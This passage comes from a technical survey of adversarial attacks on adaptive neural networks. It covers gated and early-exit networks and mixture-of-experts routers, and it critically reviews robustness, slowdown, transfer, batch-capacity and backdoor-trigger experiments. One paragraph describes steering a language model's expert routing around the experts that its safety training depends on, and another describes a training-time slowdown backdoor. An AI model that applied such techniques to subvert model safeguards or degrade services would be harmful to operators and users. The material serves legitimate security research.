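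The corrected attack adds the slope of the soft gate times 2. With λ = 10, this term is 3.93, and the total slope becomes 2.93. The score now seems to rise towards the right, so the attacker moves left to 0.6, where the true score is 1.80. The result depends on λ:

| λ | Missing term at 0.9 | Corrected slope | Attack moves to | True score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.2 | 3.20 |
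| 10 | 3.93 | 2.93 | 0.6 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1.2 | 3.20 |

The attack moves left only when λ is between about 2 and 45. Below that range, the soft gate rises too slowly to outweigh the ordinary slope, and above it, the gate is almost flat at 0.9.

An ordinary attack that moved right in small steps of 0.03 and kept its best point would reach 0.99, with a score of 1.82, before crossing the gate. That is almost as good as the corrected attack's result, so the lagged gradient should do the most harm when the steps are large.

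### Accuracy under the ordinary and corrected attacks

Tao and colleagues compared two adaptive networks, SkipNet and DynConv, with fixed residual networks of the same depth. DynConv decides for each position in a feature map whether to run a convolution there. Without an attack, all the networks scored about 93% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy after an attack with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget in one step. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

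| Adaptive network and data | Budget | Ordinary attack | Corrected attack | Fixed network, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 26.7% | 25.5% | 36.0% |
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 11.8% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| DynConv, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 42.1% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| DynConv, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 22.9% | 6.6% | 16.8% |
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 1 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 4 | 11.6% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
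| DynConv, ImageNet | 1 | 11.7% | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| DynConv, ImageNet | 4 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 10.1% |

The correction helps little at the smallest budget and a lot at the larger one, as the one-dimensional example would suggest. On ImageNet, the ordinary attack on SkipNet was less effective with a larger budget, with accuracy rising from 9.5% at a budget of 2 to 15.3% at 8. But the fixed network's accuracy also rose, from 8.4% to 12.9%, so gates cannot explain all of the overshooting.

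The missing term may not explain all of the gain either. Tao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 40 and found low values worked best for large steps. At λ = 0.0001, the soft gate is close to 0.5 for any ordinary score and has almost no slope, so the missing term nearly vanishes. The attack then follows the gradient of a network in which every optional layer runs at half strength. Averaging the two paths could by itself improve a one-step attack.

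When allowed 100 steps and changes to every pixel, the ordinary and corrected attacks both fooled SkipNet and DynConv on every CIFAR-10 image. To make the task harder, Tao and colleagues let the attacks change only 5% of the pixels, by at most 8 brightness levels. The correction then raised the success rate of four standard attacks by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. For AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, the rate on SkipNet rose from 54.0% to 54.6%. Some of these gains may come from tuning, because Tao and colleagues searched for the best λ in each setting.

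The corrected attack flipped about as many gates as the ordinary one. At a budget of 8, the one-step versions of both changed about 17% of SkipNet's 53 gates on CIFAR-10, or nine gates. When all pixels were available, the 100-step corrected attack changed slightly fewer gates than the ordinary one. Tao and colleagues had expected the corrected attack to make the path more disordered, but the results suggest that its effect depends more on which gates flip than on how many.

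These tests do not show that adaptive networks are generally weaker or stronger than fixed ones. Under the ordinary attack, SkipNet was less robust than its fixed counterpart on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, although Tao and colleagues describe it as less robust without making that distinction. Under the corrected attack with a budget of at least 2, both adaptive networks did worse than the fixed ones. In the 100-step tests, however, corrected AutoAttack fooled DynConv on 47.9% of images, while ordinary AutoAttack fooled its fixed counterpart on 58.3%. SkipNet was fooled slightly more often than its counterpart, on 54.6% of images compared with 50.8%.

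### Sparse convolution in three dimensions

The correction can make a large difference even over many steps if the input affects the network mainly through its gates. For example, networks for 3D scans often divide space into small cubes and compute only at cubes that contain points. Moving a point slightly can empty one cube and fill another, which changes where the network computes.

On ScanNet, a set of indoor scans, such a network's predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 72.2% on average. Tao and colleagues ran 50-step attacks that could move each point by up to one centimetre along each axis. The ordinary attack reduced the average overlap to 55.5%, and the corrected attack reduced it to 10.9% but used 3.6 times as much computation.

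On SemanticKITTI, a set of outdoor scans, the two attacks differed by less than one percentage point. The SemanticKITTI network also receives the points' coordinates as numerical features, so the ordinary gradient still shows how moving a point affects the answer. The ScanNet network receives only colours as features, so the ordinary gradient gives the attack much less information about the effect of moving a point.

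The choice of soft substitute for the gate also mattered. With a limit of half a centimetre, a sigmoid-like function lowered the ScanNet score to 25.8%. Bilinear interpolation, a smoother approximation, left it at 68.1%. The ordinary attack, which uses no substitute, left it at 60.4%, so a poor approximation can be less effective than none.

### Fixed networks and their early-exit versions

*Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (Haque and Yang, 2023) studies how attacks transfer between fixed networks and networks with early exits. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fixed networks are VGG-16, a 56-layer residual network and MobileNet, and the early-exit versions are those designed by Kaya and colleagues.

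The attacker sees only the labels that the target returns. It queries the target with half of the held-out validation images, plus noisy and brightened copies, and trains a surrogate on the returned labels. If the target is fixed, the surrogate has early exits, and vice versa. On average, perturbations made on early-exit surrogates fooled fixed targets more often than perturbations made on fixed surrogates fooled early-exit targets. The pattern held for an attack that adds momentum to its steps and for the larger images of Tiny ImageNet.

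Haque and Yang suggest that perturbations transfer better from early-exit networks because these networks use fewer parameters per image. But two of their three pairs also differ in architecture. One pair tests attacks in both directions between a fixed residual network and an early-exit VGG-16. Perturbations might transfer better from VGG-16 to a residual network than the other way round even if neither had exits. Only the MobileNet pair avoids this problem.

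Making adversarial examples on an early-exit surrogate also takes less computation. With PGD, more than 70% of the examples came from the first three exits, and for these the attacker did not have to run the later layers. The reduction was less consistent for the one-step attack, where in some cases more than half of the examples came from later exits.

The two kinds of surrogate produced images of almost equal quality, with peak signal-to-noise ratios of 23.19 and 23.20 decibels. These ratios correspond to a typical change of about 18 brightness steps per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale, more than twice the common limit of 8. The transfer results may therefore not hold for fainter perturbations.

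### Placing the first exit earlier

Haque and Yang also tested the early-exit version on perturbations aimed at a fixed network's final classifier and checked which exit first gave a wrong label. When the attacker had the fixed network's weights, the first exit mislabelled more than 77% of the examples in every combination of network and dataset.

First exits were more robust to perturbations made on a surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, more than 45% of the adversarial examples made this way failed to fool the first exit of VGG-16. That exit comes after only two layers, while the other two networks do more computation before their first exit. Haque and Yang conclude that placing the first exit earlier can make a network more robust.

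The evidence for this is limited because it comes from comparing exits in three different architectures, not from moving the exit within one network. VGG-16 might have resisted the perturbations for a reason other than the position of its exit. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 30% of the examples failed to fool the first exit of any of the three networks. An earlier exit also has fewer layers to classify an image with, and an attacker who knows where it is can target it directly.

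As Hong and colleagues also found, attacks designed to cause wrong answers added little computation.

### An attack on the early exits alone

Haque and Yang also designed the Early Attack, which leaves the final classifier's label unchanged while making every early exit predict something else. Let p be the original final label, yᵢ(p) the probability that exit i gives it, and N the final exit. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

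L = α · L₁ + L₂,

where

L₁ = − Σ max(y_N(p) − y_N(j), 0), summed over the other labels j

L₂ = Σ yᵢ(p), summed over the early exits.

Lowering L₁ strengthens the original label at the final exit, and lowering L₂ weakens it at the early exits. The printed formula for L₂ also includes the final exit, which contradicts the stated aim.

For example, a network has two early exits and three labels, the first of which is "cat". On a clean image of a cat, both early exits give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the final exit gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. L₁ is then −1.70 and L₂ is 1.80, so with α = 1 the loss is 0.10. If the attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.1 and 0.2 at the early exits and changes the final probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to −0.80, but the final label is still "cat".

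The attack counts as a success only if the final label stays the same and every early exit disagrees with it.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 11% | 97% |
| 56-layer residual network | 81% | 96% |

PGD and the fast gradient sign method succeeded on at most 2% of images, which is unsurprising because neither is designed to preserve the final label. The figures in the table use the best α for each case. On the residual network with CIFAR-10, success ranged from 7% at α = 0.001 to 81% at α = 1.

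Haque and Yang attribute the failures to exits that depend heavily on each other. In MobileNet, only two layers separate the last early exit from the final classifier, and on CIFAR-10 these two usually kept the same label. They therefore expect more exits to make the attack harder, but did not test this by varying the number of exits in one network.

Their success measure is stricter than an attacker needs, because only the exit where the image stops affects the answer. It is also looser because it ignores confidence. If an early exit gives "dog" 0.5, "truck" 0.4 and "cat" 0.1, it counts as fooled, but with a confidence threshold of 0.8 the image would continue. If no other exit stopped it, the network would return the correct label after doing all its computation. The Early Attack can therefore cause either a wrong answer or a slowdown, and the success rates do not separate the two.

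The attack transferred poorly between networks. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made for one network fooled an average of only 0.7 to 2.3 of another network's early exits, though they left its final label unchanged for 73% to 89% of images. On CIFAR-100, they fooled an average of up to 3.3 exits but left the final label unchanged for only 38% to 79% of images.

### How these attacks differ from attacks on fixed networks

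An adaptive network gives the attacker more targets. A fixed network's answer changes only if its final classifier's label changes, but a multi-exit network can return a different answer even when every classifier keeps its label. Suppose an early exit correctly predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.82, the threshold is 0.8, and every later exit predicts "dog". Lowering the early exit's confidence to 0.79 makes the network return "dog". This attack works only when the exits already disagree, which Kaya and colleagues found to be common among a network's errors.

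Attackers can also target an adaptive network's computation and the path an input takes through it. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of exit can reveal private information about the input through the response time, although their attacker manipulates the model rather than the input.

The attacker's objective is also discontinuous, so a smaller step does not always make the gradient's prediction more accurate. The jumps can help the attacker too, because flipping one skip, exit or routing decision may lower the correct class's score more than many small steps that leave the network's execution path unchanged.

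Some successful attacks do not show up in accuracy tests. These include slowdowns that preserve the label and the Early Attack, which leaves the final classifier's accuracy unchanged. A developer who tests only the final layer would not notice the Early Attack, even if users of the early-exit version received wrong answers.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

An adaptive network may survive an attack only because the attack is unsuited to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a form of this problem called gradient masking, in which the local gradient is a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example. Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons a defence seems to work and later fails.

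Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately used discontinuities as a defence. Their networks keep the k largest outputs of a layer and set the rest to zero, much as a top-k router selects experts. They reported that these networks were more robust than ordinary ones in every white-box test. But Tramèr and colleagues later defeated this defence and twelve others, although almost all of them had already been tested against adaptive attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a white-box attack on k-winners-take-all that used 400 PGD steps and averaging to estimate the gradient better.

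DynConv's CIFAR-10 results show the same risk for adaptive networks. At a budget of 4, DynConv looked more robust than the fixed network under the ordinary one-step attack but less robust under the corrected one. Its advantage in the 100-step tests is more credible because the correction barely changed those results, although a better attack might still remove it. Haque and Yang's conclusion that early-exit networks are more robust than fixed ones needs similar caution, since it rests largely on perturbations made without any knowledge of the exits.

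*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (Jung and Lau, 2026) tests a system that sends a CIFAR-10 image to a second group of classifiers if the first group disagrees too much about it. Under a strong gradient attack, the system scored 63.0%, while a plain average of all the classifiers scored 24.0%. The attack on the average used that model's own gradient, but the attack on the routed system kept using the group chosen for the original image, even if the perturbation had moved the image to the other group. Jung and Lau acknowledge that this is not a fully adaptive test and leave tests for gradient masking to future work.

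They also tried perturbations made on a separate model, which do not depend on gradients from either system. Against these, the plain average did slightly better than the routed system (89.3% versus 86.1%). Transferred perturbations are weaker, so this does not prove that the routed system's large advantage came from the frozen route. An attack that recomputes the route at every step would show how much of the advantage remains.

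## Experiments on expert routers

Small changes to an image often change which experts a router picks. In the main experiment on this question, from 2022, the mixture of experts still made fewer errors than a similar dense model, which has a single sub-network in place of the experts. Other tests show that a badly chosen expert can make the answer wrong. Both findings can be true if perturbations mostly make the router switch between experts that would have given similar outputs.

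### How often the experts change

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked V-MoE, a vision transformer in which every second feedforward layer is a mixture of 32 experts and a router picks two experts for each token. They trained the model on JFT-300M, a private image collection, fine-tuned it on ImageNet and ran 40 steps of PGD with different perturbation budgets.

They measured routing changes token by token. For each token, they counted the experts that the router picked both before and after the attack, and divided by the number it picked at either time. The rate of change is 1 minus the average of this ratio. A token that keeps both experts contributes 0, one that swaps a single expert contributes 2/3, and one that swaps both contributes 1. If a share a of the tokens swaps one expert and a share b swaps both, then

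rate = (2/3) · a + b.

In the first plotted layer, the rate peaked near 0.2 under PGD, so between 20% and 30% of tokens lost at least one expert. Running AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps raised the peak to about 0.5, so between 50% and 75% of tokens lost at least one expert. Both attacks target the classification loss and change the routing only as a side effect, so an attack aimed at the router could probably change more.

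*FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports a much steadier router. Its model recognises faces in low-resolution images and sends each token to two of three experts. Under PGD, the experts handled 32.6%, 34.6% and 32.8% of the work. Narayan and Patel conclude that adversarial noise hardly affects the router, but their measurements do not establish this.

Equal shares do not show that individual tokens kept their experts. Suppose three tokens use experts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. An attack moves the first token to 2 and 3, the second to 1 and 3, and the third to 1 and 2. Every token has swapped one expert, but each expert still processes two tokens. The token-by-token measure gives this example a rate of 2/3, the maximum for FaceMoE, because any two pairs of its three experts share at least one. A router that picked experts at random would also give each one about a third of the work,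 and FaceMoE's training includes a load-balancing loss that encourages equal shares.

The attack may also have been weak. On TinyFace, a set of low-resolution faces, PGD lowered the share of faces that the model identified at the first attempt from 76.2% to 73.4%. PGD usually lowers an undefended network's accuracy far more.

### How much the answer suffers

On clean ImageNet images, V-MoE had an error rate of 17.8% and the dense model had 19.3%. V-MoE also had the lower error rate across a wide range of perturbation budgets, under both PGD and AutoPGD. AutoPGD changed far more of V-MoE's routing choices than PGD did, but it caused only slightly more errors in all the models.

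V-MoE uses 12.4 billion operations per image, 39% more than the dense model's 8.9 billion. The two models therefore use only roughly equal computation, although Puigcerver and colleagues describe it as equal. They also trained a larger dense model, which roughly matched V-MoE under attack but used 17.9 billion operations, 44% more than V-MoE. V-MoE therefore seems to give more robustness for the computation it uses, but a dense model with 12.4 billion operations would have been a more direct comparison.

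Puigcerver and colleagues attribute this robustness to experts that give similar outputs where their scores tie. They add that the experts cannot be alike everywhere, or V-MoE would be no more accurate than the dense model. Their tests with different numbers of experts also suggest some redundancy. On JFT-300M, robustness improved up to 16 experts and then levelled off. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts had roughly the same accuracy under attack.

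These tests may underestimate the danger. When a router replaces one expert with another, the gradient lacks the same term that Tao and colleagues found missing for layer gates, so PGD has little information about which replacements would do the most harm.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) directly tests how much using the wrong experts harms a language model's predictions. The model has 32 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. Teng, Li and Wen replaced each token's highest-ranked experts with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, rose from 3.187 to 7.249. This means the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 1,400.

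Teng and colleagues present this test, which replaces every token's top experts with middle-ranked ones, as a realistic case in which the router makes plausible but imperfect choices. For a small perturbation, it is closer to a worst case. When an input is near a routing boundary, a small perturbation swaps the lowest-ranked expert in use for the highest-ranked one not in use. Replacing all the top experts with middle-ranked ones requires many such swaps. The result shows that experts far apart in the ranking are not interchangeable, but it does not show how much a typical swap harms performance.

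Narayan and Patel changed FaceMoE's experts in several ways and measured the effect on TinyFace:

| Change to the model | Faces identified at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| One expert removed | 75.1% |
| Two experts removed | 68.6% to 70.0% |
| Experts switched | 69.7% |
| Experts assigned at random | 75.4% |

Random assignment does surprisingly little harm. This row probably describes a model trained without a learned router, because the paper reports identical results for such a model elsewhere. If so, its experts never specialised, and each learned to handle any token. Learned routing adds only 0.8 percentage points to accuracy, but once the experts have specialised, switching them lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. This fits the misrouting theorem of Sun and colleagues, in which specialised experts do badly on inputs meant for other experts.

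### Bounded scores and steadier routing

Changing how a router scores the experts can make it steadier. Yang and colleagues tested this in L2R with versions of the language model OLMoE. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the routers' inputs and checked whether the top expert stayed the same.

| Router | Top expert unchanged | Top expert changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | 97.4% | 2.6% |
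| Linear with bounded scores | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Low-rank, unbounded scores | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Low-rank, bounded scores | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A low-rank router compresses each token before scoring the experts, here from 2,048 numbers to a vector q with only two. It compares q with a learned vector kᵢ for each expert. The unbounded score is the ordinary dot product,

zᵢ = ‖q‖ · ‖kᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. An expert with a long vector can therefore outscore one whose vector points much more closely in the token's direction. L2R limits the influence of both lengths:

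zᵢ = φ(‖q‖) · ψ(‖kᵢ‖) · cos θᵢ.

In the language model, φ(‖q‖) is 1 + tanh(‖q‖), which lies between 1 and 2. The other function, ψ(‖kᵢ‖), is 1 + (‖kᵢ‖ − 1)/4. It has no upper limit, but it reduces any length above 1 to a quarter of its effect, so an expert vector of length 3 counts as 1.5.

For example, q and expert A's vector both have length 1 and point in the same direction, while expert B's vector has length 3 and lies 65 degrees away. With the dot product, A scores 1.00 and B scores 3 × cos 65° = 1.27, so the router picks B. Moving q by 0.10 in the right direction is enough to flip the choice. With the compressed length, B scores 0.63 before multiplication by φ, so the router picks A, and flipping the choice requires moving q by 0.26.

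The same change could leave a token that points in another direction closer to a boundary, so compression does not make every token safer. Yang and colleagues expect compression to change what the router learns. If lengthening an expert's vector raises its score only a little, training has to raise the score by turning the vector towards the right tokens.

The function φ also has to work through training, because it multiplies all the experts' scores for a token by the same number, which cannot change their order. With a dot product, a token with a very short q gives every expert a score near zero, so the experts' weights are almost equal. Since φ is always at least 1, the scores still reflect differences in direction. In the low-rank router with one vector per expert, bounding the scores raised the average gap between the top two from 0.01 to 0.18. Part of this increase may come only from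 a change in the scale of the scores, but the share of unchanged top experts does not depend on the scale.

Bounded scores can still be very sensitive to small changes in q when q is short. The bound on their slope contains the term φ(‖q‖)/‖q‖, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. A perpendicular change of 0.1 rotates a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 0.1 by 45 degrees. The Lipschitz bound in L2R therefore assumes that q has a minimum length.

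The improvement from 67.3% to 98.5% comes mostly from fixing instability in the unbounded low-rank design. Bounded scores prevent about 40% of the changes that occur with the standard linear router, and those were already rare. L2R's results are also not evidence of protection from attacks, because the noise was random.

The full version, which gives each expert 16 vectors, raised the average score on a set of language tests from 39.6 to 43.3. It also increased the time to generate each token from 43.8 to 47.1 milliseconds.

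### Other users' inputs in the same batch

Some routers do not depend only on the user's own input. A server processes many inputs together in a batch, and many mixtures limit how many tokens an expert may take from it. A common limit is

capacity = c · k · T / E,

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, E the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and c a factor that leaves some spare room. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the system either sends the extra ones to other experts or lets them skip the expert.

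*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows how an attacker can exploit this limit. Suppose a router sends each of the twelve tokens in a batch to one of four experts, and c is 1. Each expert then has room for three tokens. A user's token would normally go to expert 2, but three of the attacker's tokens come earlier in the batch and fill that expert. The user's token has to go elsewhere, so the answer may change even though the user's input has not.

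The attack does not change the router's scores for the victim's token, so moving that token further from a routing boundary offers no protection. However, the attacker's inputs must share a batch with the victim's and fill the experts that the victim's tokens need before those tokens are assigned. The 2024 paper demonstrates the attack as a proof of concept in a toy setting, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how easily an attacker could exploit it on a commercial service.

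Puigcerver and colleagues had already tried to exploit capacity limits by adding V-MoE's load-balancing losses to the attack's objective, so that the perturbation would push too many tokens towards the same experts. This gave the attacker no significant advantage. Their attack made the load less balanced in general, whereas an attacker who shares a batch with a victim can try to fill particular experts.

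A larger c makes the attack harder because each expert has room for more tokens, and processing tokens in random order makes it less reliable. Removing the limit prevents the attack completely, since every token then reaches its chosen experts. The OLMoE models in the L2R experiments use this "dropless" routing. But without a limit, an expert chosen by many tokens can receive far more work than the others, and the RepetitionCurse attack exploits this imbalance to slow servers down.

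### Training experts and routers to withstand attacks

Adversarial training, which includes perturbed inputs in the training data, can make routing more stable. When Puigcerver and colleagues fine-tuned V-MoE on images perturbed by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, attacks generally changed fewer expert choices in all the layers they examined. V-MoE also remained more robust than a dense model with the same training. However, its error rate on clean ImageNet images rose from 17.8% to 49.8%.

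In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced residual blocks or single convolutional layers in 18-layer and 50-layer residual networks with small mixtures of experts, then tested the networks on CIFAR-100 with the PGD and AutoPGD attacks. The mixtures improved robustness little or not at all after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they outperformed the original networks, especially in the 50-layer version. One mixture near the end of the network worked better than several, and adding experts helped only up to about eight.

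Pavlitska and colleagues also switched off the router and sent every image through one fixed expert. In some adversarially trained models, single experts were more robust than the complete mixture. The best expert classified about 25% of attacked images correctly, up to 7.5 percentage points more than the original network.

These models were trained with the switch loss, a common load-balancing loss, but it failed to spread the images evenly. A few experts received most of the images and therefore most of the adversarial training, which Pavlitska and colleagues suggest may explain their robustness. Another possible explanation is that an attacker cannot change the routing when the expert is fixed. The experiments did not measure how often attacks changed the routing, so they do not separate these explanations. The best expert was also chosen after seeing the test results, which makes its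 advantage look larger than a developer could expect on new images. Among the complete mixtures, those trained with an entropy loss, which balanced the experts better, were the most robust.

Training can also make the experts better at handling tokens that the router should have sent elsewhere. The method of Teng and colleagues gives each expert in a layer a weight μᵢ and updates the weights by

μ ← softmax(μ + η · ℓ),

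where ℓ contains a running average of the loss attributed to each expert, and η controls how strongly the weights respond. Experts with higher losses get higher weights, so training puts more effort into improving them. The router's rule for choosing experts does not change.

Forced misrouting raised the loss from 3.187 to 7.249 without this training and from 3.182 to 7.071 with it, an increase only 4.3% smaller. One reason for the small effect may be that the method changes the weights very little. In the best version of this model, η was 0.001, so if the losses attributed to two experts differ by 1, their weights differ by only about 0.1%. The method did improve average accuracy on seven language tests, from 54.0% to 55.2%, and from 66.3% to 67.7% in a larger model, but these gains are not evidence of resistance to attacks.

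Pavlitska and colleagues describe two other methods, which train the router itself. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) jointly trains the routers and the paths through the experts to be robust. A 2025 method by Kada and colleagues makes routing in vision transformers less sensitive to changes in the input.

Attackers can also steer a language model's routing away from the experts its safety training depends on. As a defence, researchers have proposed routing-consistency training, which penalises the router for departing from the expert choices it makes when the model responds safely. This training also needs a balancing loss, because the router could otherwise avoid the penalty by sending every token to the same experts, leaving the others unused.

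## Attacks without model access and their cost on real hardware

Most of the slowdown attacks described so far need the victim network's weights, which a company can keep secret. In experiments, attackers without the weights have also slowed adaptive networks, though usually by much less. The harm also depends on the hardware. On a single device, a slowdown adds computation, while in a system spread over several machines, changing one exit or routing decision can add an extra transfer between machines or leave most of the processors idle.

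### Perturbations made on another network

Hong and colleagues tested whether DeepSloth also works as a transfer attack. The victim model classified CIFAR-10 images in every test. The table adds the rise in average computation, calculated from the efficacy scores. SkipNet has no exits, so its row gives the share of computation it saves.

| Surrogate | Victim | Victim's efficacy or saving | Rise in computation | Victim's accuracy |
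|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | VGG-16 | 0.77 to 0.63 | 61% | 88% to 78% |
| VGG-16 | MSDNet | 0.89 to 0.87 | 18% | 85% to 73% |
| VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.77 to 0.63 | 61% | 88% to 83% |
| MSDNet | SkipNet | 50% to 32% | 36% | 94% to 37% |

By comparison, the white-box attack raised VGG-16's computation by about 330%.

In the first two rows, perturbations made on MSDNet clearly slowed VGG-16, while those made on VGG-16 barely changed MSDNet's efficacy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers if the surrogate makes effective use of its exits, as MSDNet does. But the victim may matter just as much. MSDNet also resisted the single perturbation for all images better than the other networks did, so it may be hard to slow with any perturbation that was not made for it. Testing both sets of perturbations on a third multi-exit network would help to separate these explanations.

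MSDNet's small change in efficacy also understates the extra work. The network normally uses about 11% of its full computation, so going to 13% is an increase of almost a fifth. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true increase could be between 9% and 29%.

The attacker does not need the victim's training data. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, lowered VGG-16's efficacy as much as MSDNet did. Hong and colleagues also trained VGG-16 surrogates on random subsets of the victim's training set, and these lowered its efficacy to between 0.66 and 0.43. They list four scores for only three settings (10%, 25% and 50% of the data), so it is unclear which score belongs to which setting, but surrogates trained on more data generally worked better. They suggest that a surrogate trained on another domain may work better than one trained on limited data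 from the right domain, but their scores support this only for the weakest of the limited-data surrogates.

The SkipNet result is the most surprising, because the perturbations were designed to defeat early exits and SkipNet uses gates. Hong and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms may share a weakness. However, the same images also cut SkipNet's accuracy to 37%, and the study did not compare them with ordinary adversarial images. SkipNet may instead run more layers on any image that has become hard to classify. Transfer between other mechanisms was uneven in the GradMDM and DeSparsify results.

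An attacker could get a better surrogate by copying the victim. Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks*, note that existing copying methods reproduce a network's answers but not its exit thresholds, and their own attack aims to copy the thresholds too. DeepSloth does not need the thresholds, because its target does not depend on them. But an attacker who knew them could tell when a perturbation was strong enough, and so could stop sooner and change the image less.

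### Watching time, traffic and energy

An attacker can also try inputs on the victim itself, provided that something reveals how long the network ran. SlowBERT, the attack by Zhang and colleagues on multi-exit language classifiers, uses the response time. This can take many requests. Suppose each layer takes 1 millisecond and the delay on the internet typically varies by 5 milliseconds from one request to the next. To tell neighbouring exits apart, the attacker might want an average that is accurate to 0.25 milliseconds, which takes

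(5 / 0.25)² = 400

requests for each candidate text. An attacker on the same local network, where delays vary less, would need far fewer.

Exit decisions are easier to observe when a network runs partly on a device and partly on a server. *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the pattern of encrypted messages reveals when such a network exits early. Its attack uses this pattern to guess the network's predictions with more than 1.85 times the accuracy of random guessing. A slowdown attacker could also use it to check whether a perturbation had kept an image from exiting early.

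EREBA, a 2022 method for testing the energy use of adaptive networks, uses energy estimates instead of the network's weights. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025), in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, count it among the few black-box attacks in this field. They report energy increases of up to 2,000% for EREBA and for sponge examples, which are inputs designed to maximise a model's energy use or delay. They say such attacks often depend on a precomputed set of inputs or an evolutionary search that requires a lot of computation, which limits their use against real systems.

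An increase of 2,000% means 21 times the normal energy. If energy is proportional to computation, an attack on gates or exits can reach that figure only if the network normally skips at least 95% of its computation. None of the average savings reported earlier is that high, so the figure is better read as an extreme case than a typical one.

### A generator that makes the perturbations

In *Dynamic Deep Neural Network Adversarial Attacks for Edge-based IoT Devices* (2022), Ayyat, Nukavarapu and Nadeem trained a network to produce slowdown perturbations. Their attack, DDAS, uses a generator G, which turns an image x into a perturbation G(x), and a discriminator, which tries to tell perturbed images from clean ones. Training minimises the average of

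L = − α · Σ wᵢHᵢ(x + G(x)) + β · L_GAN + γ · max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c).

Hᵢ is the entropy at exit i, so the first term trains the generator to make the exits' predictions uncertain. L_GAN measures how well the generator fools the discriminator. The last term penalises only perturbations longer than c. If c is 1, a perturbation of length 1.2 adds 0.2γ to the loss and one of length 0.9 adds nothing.

The weights wᵢ let the attacker choose which exits to disturb. Ayyat and colleagues attacked a 32-layer residual network with two early exits and a final one. One version of DDAS raises entropy at both early exits but penalises high entropy at the final exit, to help the network still give the right answer.

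Ayyat and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because the generator needs the probabilities from every exit during training but only the image afterwards. Training probably also requires the victim network's weights or a close copy, because the gradient has to pass through that network to reach the generator. They envisage malware that collects a device's camera images and the model's outputs, but those outputs would not normally include probabilities from exits that an image never reached.

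### A backdoor planted in training

An attacker who controls the training can make a network run slowly whenever an image contains a chosen trigger. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, added a small trigger pattern to 5%, 10% or 15% of the training images and trained the early exits to give uniform outputs when the trigger appeared. On CIFAR-10, images with the trigger ran through an average of 2.9 to 4.5 blocks. With two ordinary backdoors, which cause wrong answers, the average was 1.0 to 1.1 blocks, because the first exit was confident in the wrong class. Accuracy and speed on clean images hardly changed, so someone who tested the model on them would have little reason for suspicion. The trigger works on any image without further computation, but the attacker has to supply the model, for example as a free download, or run the service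 that trains it.

### Forcing a device to ask the cloud

A small device can run the first part of a multi-exit network and send an image to a cloud server only if the first exit's confidence is too low. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet in this way and estimated that a round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes about 11 milliseconds. They then attacked the part on the device with DeepSloth.

| Images | Sent to the cloud, no attack | Sent under attack | Average delay, no attack | Average delay under attack |
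|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

The delays are close to the share of images sent multiplied by 11 milliseconds. For Tiny ImageNet, for example,

0.67 × 11 ms = 7.4 ms.

They therefore seem to cover only the time on the network, not the computation at either end. A distant server or a slow mobile connection would make the delay longer, and slow processing on the device would make the relative increase smaller.

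The average delay rises about 20-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. Hong and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 1.5 to 5 times, which the survey *SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats as an increase in delay. The upper figure seems to come from a different comparison. On CIFAR-10 the attack adds about 10 milliseconds of delay, which is about five times the 2 milliseconds or so it takes to make a perturbation for one image.

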